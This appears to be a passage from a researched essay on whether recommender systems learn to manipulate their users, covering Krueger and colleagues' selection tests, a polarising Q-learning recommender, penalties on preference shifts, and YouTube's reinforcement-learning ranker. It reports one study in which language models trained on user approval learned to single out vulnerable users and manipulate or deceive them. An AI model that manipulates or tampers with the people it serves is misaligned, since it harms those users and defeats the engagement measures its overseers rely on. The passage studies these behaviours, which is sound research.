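Learners trained without the outer loop almost always passed both of Krueger and colleagues' tests, but those trained with it often failed. Failures were especially common in large populations, which contain more outliers, and with short intervals between comparisons, which allow more rounds of selection.

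### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. The table shows the learner's reward in each round.

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 0.5 |
| Defected | −1 | −0.5 |

Defecting always adds 0.5 to the current round's reward and subtracts 1 from the next round's. A learner that always defects earns −0.5 per round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. Krueger and colleagues set the weight on future rewards to zero, so the learner was supposed to defect and failed the test if it cooperated. For a feed, cooperating would be like showing the quarrel clip that loses two minutes tonight and gains four tomorrow.

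The learner's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. When trained alone, it learned to defect. In large populations with frequent selection, learners often cooperated instead.

This happened even when the outer loop compared them after every round, so that no comparison covered more than one reward. Krueger and colleagues explain this with an example of five cooperators, one of which switches to defecting. The defector earns 0.5, the others earn 0, and selection replaces one of them with a copy of the defector. In the next round the copy earns 0.5, but the original now faces its own earlier defection and earns −0.5. If the game continues by the same rules, both defectors soon earn −0.5 while the three cooperators still earn 0, and selection replaces the defectors.

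Krueger and colleagues suggest that the outer loop can produce cooperation in two ways. It can reward results over several rounds, and it can pick up a correlation between cooperating and good rewards, because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated last time too. They tested the two separately. An outer loop that maximised total reward over an interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round, which supports the first explanation.

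For the second, they used Q-learning, a method that keeps a running estimate of the reward from each action and usually takes the action with the higher estimate. It involved no population or selection and gave no weight to future rewards, yet in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time.

The learner's previous moves depended on its own policy, so when it switched to defecting, it earned 0.5 once and then −0.5 repeatedly, until defecting looked no better than cooperating. In the runs that failed the test, both estimates hovered around −0.07. If the previous move had been equally likely to be either one, the estimates would have been 0 for defecting and −0.5 for cooperating, and the learner would have defected.

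The result is fragile. Krueger and colleagues had to give the learner an invented memory of defecting for a reward of −0.5 and start it as if it had just cooperated; otherwise it always learned to defect. Even with that start, only 10 of 30 runs failed, counting the original five, though the failures persisted when the runs lasted 50,000 rounds instead of 3,000. A ranker that estimates clicks from its own log could make the same kind of error, because the log records how people respond to quarrels after they have already been shown many of them.

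Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy, context swapping, which rotates the learners through the copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to a competitor, the next learner to arrive, so selection stops favouring cooperation. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests, and no Q-learning run ended up mostly cooperating. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

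### A simulated news audience

Krueger and colleagues then built a crude model of a news site, with ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step one user arrives, the recommender puts an article at the top, and the user clicks on an article according to her interests. Her type's loyalty to the site then rises or falls depending on how much the top article interested her. Her type also becomes a little more interested in the top article's topic, whichever article she clicked on. This reflects the finding that people are more likely to believe a claim they have seen before.

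The recommender was a small network trained only to predict clicks. Any recommender in this model changes its audience by construction, so Krueger and colleagues tested whether selection made the change larger. They ran 20 trials of 20 learners each, with and without selection, using the same random seeds. In the runs with selection, they replaced the least accurate learners with copies of the most accurate every 10 steps.

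With selection, the learners became accurate sooner. Users' interests shifted faster and further, and the mix of users changed faster. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually made up the whole audience. When Krueger and colleagues compared learners of equal accuracy, selection produced more change above about 60% accuracy and less below it, which suggests to them that only fairly strong predictors can exploit the incentive.

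This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the unit tests. A recommender that learns faster may also settle sooner on which articles to recommend, and that alone would change the audience. Comparing recommenders of equal accuracy helps control for this, but a recommender may be accurate partly because its audience has already changed.

Context swapping also failed here. With selection, it did not significantly affect how much the audience changed, and without selection it mostly slowed learning. Krueger and colleagues think the method doesn't suit this environment because the copies of the site diverge, so a learner moved to another copy faces an audience that needs different predictions. That may be right, but if the extra change came mainly from learners profiting from their own earlier effects on users, moving them between copies should have reduced it. Some of the change is probably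 a by-product of faster learning.

### A goal of the model, of selection, or of neither

Krueger and colleagues conclude that a performance metric specifies only what a system should achieve, and that the choice of learning algorithm helps determine how the system achieves it. In the unit tests, no learner's objective included future results, yet the learners that survived selection behaved as if they were giving up immediate reward to improve those results. This behavior looks like pursuit of a goal, which raises the question of what has the goal.

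The individual learners are poor candidates for having goals. One consists of two guesses and the other of a single probability, so neither can hold an internal state that represents a future that is easier to predict. They also fail the test of adapting when the effects of their actions change. If a high guess stopped making the other number predictable, gradient descent would still pull that guess towards zero. Only selection would change, because it would no longer copy learners with high guesses. If engineers switched selection off and kept training, the high guesses would disappear even though they still made the other number predictable. The news recommender is larger, but its only input is the current user's type, so it can't observe how the audience has changed.

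The same question comes up in biology. *Samir Okasha's Philosophy* (Veit 2021) points out that people describe "mother nature" as choosing the best traits and animals as having interests and strategies. These claims are separate, because a bird can want food even if evolution wants nothing, and long tails can evolve without any bird wanting one. The behavior of the learners in the unit tests is more like the long tail than the bird's desire for food, since the training loop can select for it without the learner wanting it.

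The Price equation describes how selection changes the average level of a trait:

change in average trait = Cov(w, s) + average of (w × change in s)

Here s is how much of the trait an individual has, and w is the number of copies that individual leaves in the next generation, relative to the average. The covariance is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. Suppose two of ten learners make the high guess and are also the two best performers. Selection duplicates them and removes the two worst. The covariance is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, so the share of learners making the high guess rises from 20% to 40%. The equation's other term covers changes in the trait as it is passed on, and it is negative here because gradient descent pulls the guesses back down. Neither term refers to a goal or to the future.

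In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) show that the equation also describes the training of language models. They gave a small model arithmetic questions that came with a hint from the user, and rewarded it only for correct answers, not for deference. When the hints in training were right at least half the time, the model became deferential anyway and followed almost every wrong hint in the test.

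They compare such traits to the floppy ears that appeared in foxes bred only for tameness. The ears didn't help a fox get chosen, whereas the high guess was selected because of its effect on the next step. A change in a real feed's audience could be a side effect, like the ears, or selected for, like the high guess. Researchers could find out by breaking the link between audience changes and later accuracy, then checking whether selection still favoured the models that cause the changes.

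In the unit tests, selection has the better claim to a goal, since it would stop favouring the high guess if the guess stopped paying. But it can't plan. It can only copy what some learner already does, and in a simulation by Soubki and colleagues a trait that no output showed couldn't spread, however closely it was associated with reward. The training loop as a whole isn't directed at one outcome either, because gradient descent and selection push the guess in opposite directions. Anyone who thinks a goal requires a represented outcome should answer "neither". (A larger network under the same selection might come to represent the outcome itself, which would be a case of mesa-optimisation.)

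### Launch decisions as an outer loop

Companies do something similar when they run an A/B test, which gives different versions of a ranker to different groups of users, and launch the winner. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes roughly this process at YouTube. In the inner loop, a ranking model trains on logged data to maximise a stand-in reward. The outer loop searches for the training method, network design and reward definition that do best on business metrics in live use, where results take days or weeks to arrive.

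Language-model agents now run most of that outer loop. One agent proposes changes and tests them on logged data, and another decides which candidates to try on live users and which experiments to stop. Engineers supply the initial idea and review the final metrics. The agents run about a hundred experiments a week, compared with one to a few dozen when engineers ran them. The best single change Wang and colleagues report raised a YouTube-wide metric by only 0.08%, but selection can accumulate many small gains.

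An A/B test can lengthen a ranker's horizon even if every version trains on immediate responses. In the earlier two-evening example, the calm clip brought ten minutes each evening, while the quarrel clip brought eight the first evening and fourteen the second. If one version of the ranker opens with the calm clip and another with the quarrel clip, the calm version wins a one-day test with 10 minutes against 8. The quarrel version wins a two-day test with 22 minutes against 20, and it can be selected without anyone knowing why it won.

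Population-based training, however, copies the learned parameters, while YouTube's agents choose a configuration and train a new model with it, so selection at YouTube acts less directly on behaviour. Live tests also allow far fewer rounds of selection than a simulation that selects every ten steps.

Versions in a live test don't learn separately, either. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan et al., 2023) found in a large live test that each algorithm's results depend partly on training data its competitor generated. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) adds that keeping the groups fully apart is often infeasible. This resembles context swapping, since what one version learns helps its competitor. But each user normally stays in one group, so a version that makes its users more responsive still benefits. Moving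 users between groups every day would come closer to context swapping, but it would also make it harder for the company to notice that one version was slowly driving people away.

People can also overrule the metrics. In the system that *AutoLR* (2026) describes, engineers choose which candidates go into live tests, and a full launch must pass a review. *MLE Agents* (2026) likewise leaves the objective, the final model review and the live experiment under human control. *AgentX* (2026) presents a more automated system, which generates, tests and learns from experiments in a closed loop. A human reviewer could reject a ranker for changing its users, but only if someone had measured the change, because a rise in watch time could come from changing users or from predicting their preferences better.

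A/B testing therefore seems similar enough to population-based training to reveal the same incentives, particularly when tests are long and numerous. But a simulation with ten types of user can't show how often live feeds act on those incentives.

### The sleep reminders that kept people up

A temporary change to a feed can also have lasting effects when nobody is choosing between versions. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* examines a campaign that one of China's largest short-video platforms ran from 29 April to 6 May 2022 to discourage late-night viewing. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign. When these users opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranker added a small bonus to the clips' scores until one clip had appeared. This changed at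 most about one in 400 of a user's daily recommendations.

The researchers followed 200,000 users, half of them from the campaign group. During the campaign, 18.5% of that group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. The campaign group used the app 14.75% more late at night than the control group, and 2.18% more overall. After the bonus ended, late-night use was still 6.9% higher in the first week and 3.6% higher in the eighth. Total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks before the difference faded.

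The researchers think the ranker had underestimated some people's interest in celebrity content until their responses to the reminders corrected it. As evidence, they report that the campaign had no effect on live-stream viewing, which the boosted ranker doesn't control. The campaign group's feeds also shifted away from books and cars and towards games, anime and sports, which tended to appear in the feeds of people who liked celebrity videos. People became more likely to watch almost every kind of video the app showed them. If the clips had simply worked as advertisements for celebrities, the increase should have been largest for related videos.

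Random assignment makes the lasting rise in use convincing, but the explanation for it is less certain. Over the eight weeks after the campaign, the share of games in people's feeds rose by 3.9%, while that of celebrity videos rose by only 0.6%, which is odd if the ranker had learned that users liked celebrities. Some users may instead have got into the habit of staying up, and games and anime may be what people watch at three in the morning. The researchers also expected the largest shift among people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups weren't statistically significant.

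If the researchers are right, the ranker adjusted to tastes people already had, whereas Krueger and colleagues' recommenders changed people's tastes. An ordinary engagement test wouldn't distinguish the two. The sleep reminders would also have passed such a test, because they kept people awake.

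## A simulated news recommender that learns to polarise its users

The learners in Krueger and colleagues' tests gave up immediate reward for later reward only because an outer loop kept copying the ones that happened to do so. Reinforcement learning doesn't need an outer loop for this, because its objective already includes later clicks. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, which Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans first posted in 2021 and published in 2023, tested whether a recommender would learn to make this trade in a way that harmed its users. In their simulation, the recommender learned to show people political content they disliked, which made them easier to please afterwards.

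### Five users and one rule

In each episode, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to one user, whom the simulation picks at random from five. Each time it chooses a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and it earns 1 if the user clicks and 0 otherwise. The users start with these chances of clicking:

| User | Left-wing item | Centrist item | Right-wing item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
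| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The recommender has no access to these numbers, only to how many items from each source it has shown and how many of them the user clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate this limitation with two students, Alice and Bob, who both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice cares about politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the photos. Their click records are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

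Recommendations change users' preferences through only one rule. When a left-wing user receives a right-wing item, the simulation multiplies her chance of clicking on left-wing items by a random factor between 1.01 and 1.10, averaging 1.055, whether or not she clicks on the item she received. Right-wing users react to left-wing items in the same way. The chance can't go above 0.75, an arbitrary limit that stops users from clicking on everything their own side publishes. The centrist's preferences stay fixed because the rule applies only to left-wing and right-wing users.

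Kasirzadeh and Evans trained the recommender with Q-learning, the method from the previous section, which here keeps a running estimate of all the future clicks each action will lead to. They chose the simplest version, which stores its estimates in a table, because it provably converges towards the best policy. A neural network might have settled on a harmless policy even if a tampering one got more clicks.

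They then ran 10,000 test episodes with each user. With left-wing users, the recommender spent roughly the first quarter of an episode on centrist and left-wing items, which revealed the user's leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed right-wing items, although she rarely clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing items and collected the clicks. It did the reverse with right-wing users. The same three phases appeared with four users it had never met in training, one of whom clicked on half of all left-wing items and almost nothing else. (This is less surprising than it sounds. The recommender never knew who anyone was, and a new user produces much the same counts as an old one.)

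The centrist user was the exception, because the recommender showed this user each source roughly in proportion to the user's starting preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that it had recognised that tampering would not work. If the proportions were exact, though, it would have received about 9 clicks per episode, when showing only centrist items would have received 12. So it had probably not fully learned how to maximise clicks from this user.

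### What the sacrifice costs and earns

The rule is simple enough to calculate when giving up clicks now produces more clicks in total. Suppose the recommender has already identified the user as the strong left-wing one. Showing her a right-wing item instead of a left-wing one loses 0.3 expected clicks, since her chance of clicking is 0.1 rather than 0.4. It also raises her chance of clicking on each later left-wing item from 0.4 to 0.422 on average. That gain of 0.022 expected clicks per item makes up for the loss after 14 left-wing items, and at the start of an episode the recommender has 29 recommendations left.

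The boost lasts, so all the right-wing items should come first. If the recommender shows k of them and then only left-wing items, it can expect

0.1k + (30 − k) × 0.4 × 1.055ᵏ

clicks, provided that her chance of clicking stays below the cap. The table uses the average factor throughout.

| Right-wing items shown first | Later chance of a click on a left-wing item | Expected clicks in the episode |
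|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 12.0 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 13.6 |
| 8 | 0.61 | 14.3 |
| 11 | 0.72 | 14.8 |
| 15 | 0.75 | 12.8 |

Eleven is the best number. A twelfth would take her to the cap, and the small remaining gain wouldn't cover its cost.

A myopic system compares 0.4 with 0.1 and shows the left-wing item. It would do so no matter how strongly right-wing items polarised her, because the benefit comes only from later clicks, which it ignores. A system that counts later clicks but discounts them gains from showing the first right-wing item only if the discount factor γ is above about 0.94, and Kasirzadeh and Evans used 0.999.

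The real recommender has to profile the user first, which removes much of the gain from tampering. Suppose it spends eight recommendations on profiling, half on left-wing items and half on centrist ones, for an expected 2 clicks. With 22 recommendations left, the best number of right-wing items falls to seven, close to the quarter of an episode that the learned policy spends on them. The whole episode then brings in about 11.4 clicks, compared with 10.8 if the recommender showed only left-wing items after profiling, so tampering adds 0.6 of a click.

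Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with two baselines. The first recommended at random throughout, which by the same arithmetic earns about 7 clicks from this user. The second, similar to a bandit algorithm, recommended ten items at random and then kept choosing whichever source had done best so far. It could earn up to about 11.7 clicks, partly because about three of the random items are right-wing and happen to polarise her. They show the rewards only as plots, but report that this second baseline earned about as much as the learned policy, which fits these estimates.

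They think the similar totals make the result more worrying, because training converged on tampering every time they repeated it, even though policies that don't rely on tampering score about as high. That is a fair point about the learning algorithm, but the similar totals also mean that a platform in this simulated world could ban tampering and lose almost nothing.

The random baseline also shows that the amount of polarisation is poor evidence of a strategy. The random recommender has no strategy, but it polarises the strong left-wing user more than the learned policy does. It shows her ten right-wing items on average, which leaves her with about a 0.67 chance of clicking on left-wing ones. The learned policy shows her seven, which leaves her at about 0.58. The evidence of a strategy is in the order of the items, since the learned policy shows the unpopular ones just before they can increase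 its clicks.

### Learnable and exploited

In their two-stage definition of tampering, Kasirzadeh and Evans call it *learnable* if a recommender could raise its expected reward by influencing the user's preferences. This requires an instrumental control incentive, which a causal influence diagram can reveal. They call this incentive an "instrumental goal", although it is a property of the task, not of the recommender.

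A recommender *exploits* tampering if its policy differs, in at least one situation, from the policy the same training would have produced if recommendations didn't affect preferences. Without that effect, showing a right-wing item to a left-wing user would lose 0.3 of a click and lead to no later gain, so there would be no benefit in showing her any once the recommender had identified her as left-wing. The learned policy shows her about seven, so it exploits tampering. The simulation is small enough that this arithmetic can replace training a second recommender for comparison.

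This behavioural test is demanding because it concerns why the policy exists, so merely changing someone isn't enough to pass it. As in Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, the adaptation can belong to the training process rather than the finished policy.

Taken literally, however, "at least one situation" is too easy to satisfy. Before its last recommendation, the recommender can face about 1.6 million combinations of items shown and clicked. Two recommenders trained in the same world would almost certainly make different recommendations for at least one of them, and Kasirzadeh and Evans mention small variations between their training runs. The definition should require a consistent difference in situations that actually come up.

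The definition can also count a side effect as tampering, since even a click predictor that retrains every night would have learned from a different log if people's tastes had stayed fixed. It works best when training explicitly counts later clicks, as it does here.

### A strategy in a lookup table

The trained recommender is a table with up to 4.9 million entries, one for each of three sources in each situation. Each entry estimates how many clicks will follow if the recommender shows an item from that source now, and the recommender picks the source with the highest entry. For the strong left-wing user after profiling, the entries should be roughly 9.4 for the right-wing source and 9.3 for the left-wing one.

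This is awkward for the view that a goal must be represented inside a system. The table's entries represent an outcome, future clicks, and they determine what the recommender does, but nothing in the table represents the user's politics or how they change. The value 9.4 is larger than 9.3 because right-wing items make the user more partisan. That fact exists only in the simulator, and the table contains its consequences, added up over many episodes.

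The table also fails the devaluation test that X's ranker passed. If the company decided that clicks on partisan content were worthless, this recommender would go on polarising people until someone retrained it, because its estimates combine how people respond with what each response is worth. So although this recommender behaves the most like a manipulator, it resembles a rat acting out of habit. X's ranker resembles a rat pursuing a goal, even though it only forecasts responses and applies a short formula to them.

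The intentional stance works better here than it did for X's feed. The sentence "It wants clicks, and it knows that annoying partisans makes them more partisan" is enough to predict the three phases, their mirror image for right-wing users and the absence of tampering with centrists, whereas the mechanical alternative is to read millions of entries. By Dennett's standard, that is a good reason to say that the recommender has a goal. But "knows" is too strong if it implies that the recommender could use the same fact for another purpose.

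### Whether opposing views polarise people

The obvious objection is that the recommender only learned to exploit a polarising effect that Kasirzadeh and Evans had built into the simulation. They reply that they wanted an environment with some causal effect that a recommender could exploit, not an accurate simulation of polarisation, and that they based their environment on published findings.

The main finding comes from Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*. They surveyed 1,652 American Twitter users and offered a random group $11 to follow an automated account for a month. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, media organisations and other prominent accounts on the other political side. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative on a seven-point scale. The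 estimate rose to 0.60 for those who could answer every question about the messages. Democrats moved slightly to the left, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

The simulation makes the effect symmetrical and much stronger. Eleven opposing items raise a user's chance of clicking on her own side's content by 80%, whereas Bail and colleagues needed about 700 tweets to produce a small shift in Republicans' opinions. The comparison is rough because clicks and opinions are different measures. Bail and colleagues also warn against assuming that opposing views polarise people everywhere, and couldn't rule out that seeing more politics of any kind had caused the change.

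Later experiments mostly failed to find such an effect. In *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) tried to create conditions in which it should appear. Over twelve days, they had liberals read articles on sites such as Breitbart and conservatives read articles on sites such as *Mother Jones*. Neither group's views on five major issues became more extreme, even among people with strong political identities. The paper also describes a Facebook experiment by Levy in which news from the other side reduced dislike of the opposing party.

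In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, researchers cut like-minded content by about a third for 23,377 users during the 2020 US election. These users saw more content from the other side, but none of eight measures of their attitudes changed detectably. In *Polarization and Exposure to Cross-Partisan Media in an Electoral Autocracy*, Bowles, Larreguy and colleagues (2025) found signs of moderation after seven months of exposure to the other side's media in Türkiye.

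The rule therefore looks wrong as a general description of people, and the size of the effect it assumes matters as much as the direction. For the strong left-wing user, the first right-wing item makes up for the clicks it loses over 30 recommendations only if it raises her later chance of clicking by at least 2.6%. If the increase is smaller, the best policy never tampers. But people see far more than 30 items, and with 1,000 recommendations and no discounting, an increase of less than 0.1% would be enough.

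A recommender could also exploit some other effect. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest that it might show people basketball posts because an interest in basketball makes them respond to a particular drinks advertisement, or promote a singer whose fans comment a lot. It might also exploit the effect of hostile posts. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024) describes an experiment on X during the 2024 US campaign that moved posts expressing partisan hostility up or down people's feeds. Seeing more of these posts cooled people's feelings towards the other party by about two points on a 100-point scale, and seeing fewer warmed them by about as much. Tampering of this kind would increase engagement only if people with colder feelings also clicked more.

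Some models assume the opposite of Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026), content that matches users' opinions pushes them towards extremes, and occasionally showing them something different weakens the effect. A recommender in this model can polarise users by giving them what they already like. It loses no clicks by doing so, so we couldn't tell from its choices whether it was exploiting the change or just causing it.

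### Estimating and penalising the shift

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose that before launching a recommender, companies forecast how it will change people. The researchers train a network on records of what users saw and chose. The network estimates a user's current preferences from her history, and a separate formula converts these into the probability that she picks each item on offer. Engineers can then simulate a new recommender by letting it choose a list of items, drawing the user's choice from these probabilities, adding that choice to her history and repeating.

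Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting at around 130°. Under a rule adapted from economics, the users drifted towards preferences that they expected the feed to satisfy. Users with preferences around 80° and 270° also chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A reinforcement learner that optimised for long-run engagement drove users' preferences to one small region. A myopic recommender had a weaker version of the same effect. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's rule, however, a myopic system that had accurate information about its user would leave her preferences unchanged.

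Engagement alone can't show whether a shift in preferences is bad, because a user whose preferences have been completely rewritten may be very engaged. Carroll and colleagues therefore also scored the items she chose against her initial preferences, and against those she would have developed with a random recommender. They call the changes under a random recommender natural shifts. They then trained penalised recommenders on the sum of all three measures.

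| Recommender | Engagement | Value by starting preferences | Value by natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Reinforcement learning, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised reinforcement learner got the most engagement, but its users' choices were worth nothing when judged by their initial preferences. Adding the penalty fixed most of this problem. Carroll and colleagues describe the resulting loss as slight, but few companies would agree, since engagement fell from 7.49 to 5.28, or about 30%.

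These results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When Carroll and colleagues instead trained the penalised recommender on users simulated from the logs, it still scored 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained the same way. The learned user model was less reliable for evaluating recommenders. It overestimated the original unpenalised recommender's score as 8.91 instead of 6.33, although it still ranked it below the penalised one. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setup in which reinforcement learning would manipulate users, so the experiment can't show how common such behaviour is.

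The random recommender is a questionable standard for natural change. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation it polarises partisans more than the tampering policy does, and this method would treat the result as safe. The penalty also measures only how far people have moved, so it can't distinguish a recommender that relies on moving them from one that moves them as a side effect. That may be an advantage for protecting users, but the distinction is needed to decide whether the recommender has a goal.

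Kasirzadeh and Evans are more pessimistic about repairs. They argue that a system can still learn to tamper with users as long as it plans ahead and its reward depends on observable engagement, and that no commercial platform will give up engagement. Solutions to reward tampering, in which a system alters the function that scores it, don't apply either, because here the system leaves that function alone and changes the user, who is part of the environment. The penalised objective still counts engagement, so the system can still raise its reward by using recommendations to change users' preferences, but the gain is much smaller.

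Penalising polarisation creates its own difficulties. *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks* (2026) analyses objectives that reward engagement and penalise polarisation, and finds that the weights on these terms partly determine whether opinions evolve sensibly. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) notes that most research has tried to remove incentives to influence people, and that few researchers have asked what a system should optimise when preferences legitimately change.

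### More realistic users

Since 2025, several researchers have replaced these simple users with more complex ones, though mostly to study how recommendations affect people rather than what recommenders learn to do. *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System* (Davidson and Ye, 2025) simulates a large population that forms opinions while the recommender responds to its engagement. Many kinds of content did not change opinions at all, which would leave a tampering policy with fewer options. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and deliberately ignore some recommendations. Under certain conditions, recommendations eventually stop affecting such a user's opinion directly. Kasirzadeh and Evans's users can't resist in this way, because the right-wing items affect them even if they don't click.

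Other simulations use language models as users. *SimUSER* (2025) showed 50 of these simulated users only action and horror films, and they came to rate those genres higher, particularly after 20 pages of recommendations. This is the opposite of a backfire effect. If people respond to politics in the same way, showing right-wing items to a left-wing user would make her like them more, and the sacrifice in the second phase would be wasted.

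*Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) lets posts reinforce a user's opinion, change it or provoke a reaction against it. In networks of 100 users, all four recommendation methods increased polarisation, by 0.05 to 0.12 on the researchers' scale. Part of the increase seems to come from users seeing more posts, since the differences shrank when users without recommendations saw as many. *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026) gives its users personas, memories and the ability to reflect, but it measures how varied their feeds are rather than polarisation. Neither experiment tests whether a recommender would learn to show people unpopular posts now to get clicks later.

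*Coevolution of Opinion Dynamics and Recommendation System* (2024) trained reinforcement learners to move opinions. The learners controlled two artificial accounts and used them to bring simulated users, based on Yelp data, to a chosen opinion. The researchers set this goal by picking the opinion and rewarding the learners for reaching it, whereas Kasirzadeh and Evans did not make polarising users a goal in their simulation.

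The most similar result with more realistic users comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) used reinforcement learning to train language models to earn approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved properly with everyone else, much as the news recommender profiles people before it tampers with them. Unlike a chatbot, which can write whatever will work on a particular person, a ranker can only choose from posts that other people have written.

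## YouTube's recommender, its long-term reward and what audits found

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender learned to polarise people because its reward counted clicks up to 30 recommendations ahead. YouTube is a sensible place to look for a similar strategy in a deployed system. It has also trained part of its recommender by reinforcement learning, Google's engineers have described the method in some detail, and outside researchers have spent years checking whether the site leads people towards extreme politics.

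### From clicks to expected watch time

YouTube's algorithm originally favoured videos that people were likely to click on. Creators exploited this with exaggerated titles and salacious thumbnails, according to The New York Times' *The Making of a YouTube Radical* (2019). In March 2012 the company gave more weight to watch time, and within weeks views were falling while total watch time grew.

The Google engineers Paul Covington, Jay Adams and Emre Sargin explained how a later version estimated watch time in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (2016). The ranking network learns from a log of clicks, but each click counts in proportion to the minutes watched, while each ignored video counts once. Suppose YouTube shows a video 100 times, and five people click on it and watch for ten minutes each. The network learns odds of 50 to 95, or 0.53, which is close to the true average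 of 0.5 minutes per showing. (The two numbers stay close as long as most people don't click.)

This ranker's horizon ends with the video, so a clip gets no credit for what the user watches afterwards.

*Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes a ranker that simultaneously predicts engagement, such as clicks and watch time, and satisfaction, such as likes and dismissals. As in X's ranker, a formula combines these predictions using weights that people set.

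### How long "long-term" was

*Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2018) describes a component of YouTube's recommender built to maximise each user's long-term satisfaction. It uses REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed it.

Each video gets an immediate reward that depends on what the user did with it, and ignored videos get zero. The algorithm also credits a video with the discounted rewards that came after it. If the reward were minutes watched and the discount factor γ were 0.9, a user who watched 10 minutes of one video, 20 of the next and 5 of a third would give the first video a credit of 10 + 18 + 4.05, or about 32.

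The sum covered 4 to 10 hours, so "long-term" meant roughly the rest of the evening. In the earlier two-evening example, the quarrel clip's extra minutes came a day later, outside that window, so this recommender would have shown the calm clip. Chen, Beutel and colleagues also give a practical reason for using γ, which is that it makes the training estimates less noisy.

The recommender's state tracks users' changing tastes, but its reward doesn't measure them directly. The state is a list of numbers that summarises a user's interests, and a recurrent network updates it after each video she engages with. The policy chooses videos based on the current state, without simulating how its choice would affect her. A change in her taste increases the reward only if it leads her to watch more within the few hours that the reward covers.

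The simulated tampering strategy would be hard to learn here because YouTube's engineers trained the policy only on recommendations that earned some immediate reward. A video that the user ignored got no credit for anything that followed. In the simulation, the strong left-wing user ignored nine out of ten right-wing items, but even the ignored items polarised her. At the start of an episode, showing her one right-wing item and then only left-wing ones leads to an expected 12.3 clicks, against 12.0 for left-wing items throughout. A learner that counts all of these clicks would therefore favour the right-wing item. A learner that gives credit only after a click would instead value the first item at her chance of clicking it multiplied by the expected clicks in an episode where she does. That gives about 1.3 for the right-wing item and 5.0 for the left-wing one, so this learner would never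 start tampering. It could still learn to favour a video that people watch briefly but that tends to start a long session.

The training data also make strategies harder to learn. The learner can't experiment freely on live users, so it trains on logs of what older versions and other parts of the system showed. Without a correction, it would pick up their biases. Chen, Beutel and colleagues illustrate this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and a log in which the worst items appear most often. An uncorrected learner mostly picks items of middling value and picks the best one less than 5% of the time, while a corrected learner always picks the best one.

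The correction weights each logged example by the new policy's probability of showing the video, divided by the old system's. If the old system offered someone cello lessons once in 1,000 recommendations and the new policy would offer them once in 100, each logged success counts ten times. The engineers cap this weight at about 20 because a few lucky examples could otherwise dominate the training.

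A full correction would also account for how often the new policy would bring users to the state in which a video is recommended, and for what it would show them afterwards. The engineers left both out to keep the estimates stable. A video's credit therefore reflects what happened when older systems chose the videos that came next. If one video makes people more receptive to another, the model can learn this only if older systems happened to show them in that order. But the model trains continuously on data less than a day old, so a sequence that earns high reward could still build up over many rounds of training.

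This recommender is also one of many programs that propose candidate videos, and a separate model ranks all the candidates. If that model favours videos that people will enjoy now, it will probably rank a suggestion lower when its benefits come later.

### The "addiction machine"

In June 2019, the New York Times article called this recommender "a kind of long-term addiction machine". It quoted a talk from that February by Minmin Chen, the paper's lead author, who said that the system was YouTube's most successful launch in two years and had raised views across the site by nearly 1%. Chen also said, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". A YouTube spokesman confirmed that the company used reinforcement learning but disputed that it was the most successful change in two years. He said it was meant to make recommendations more accurate by removing a bias towards popular content.

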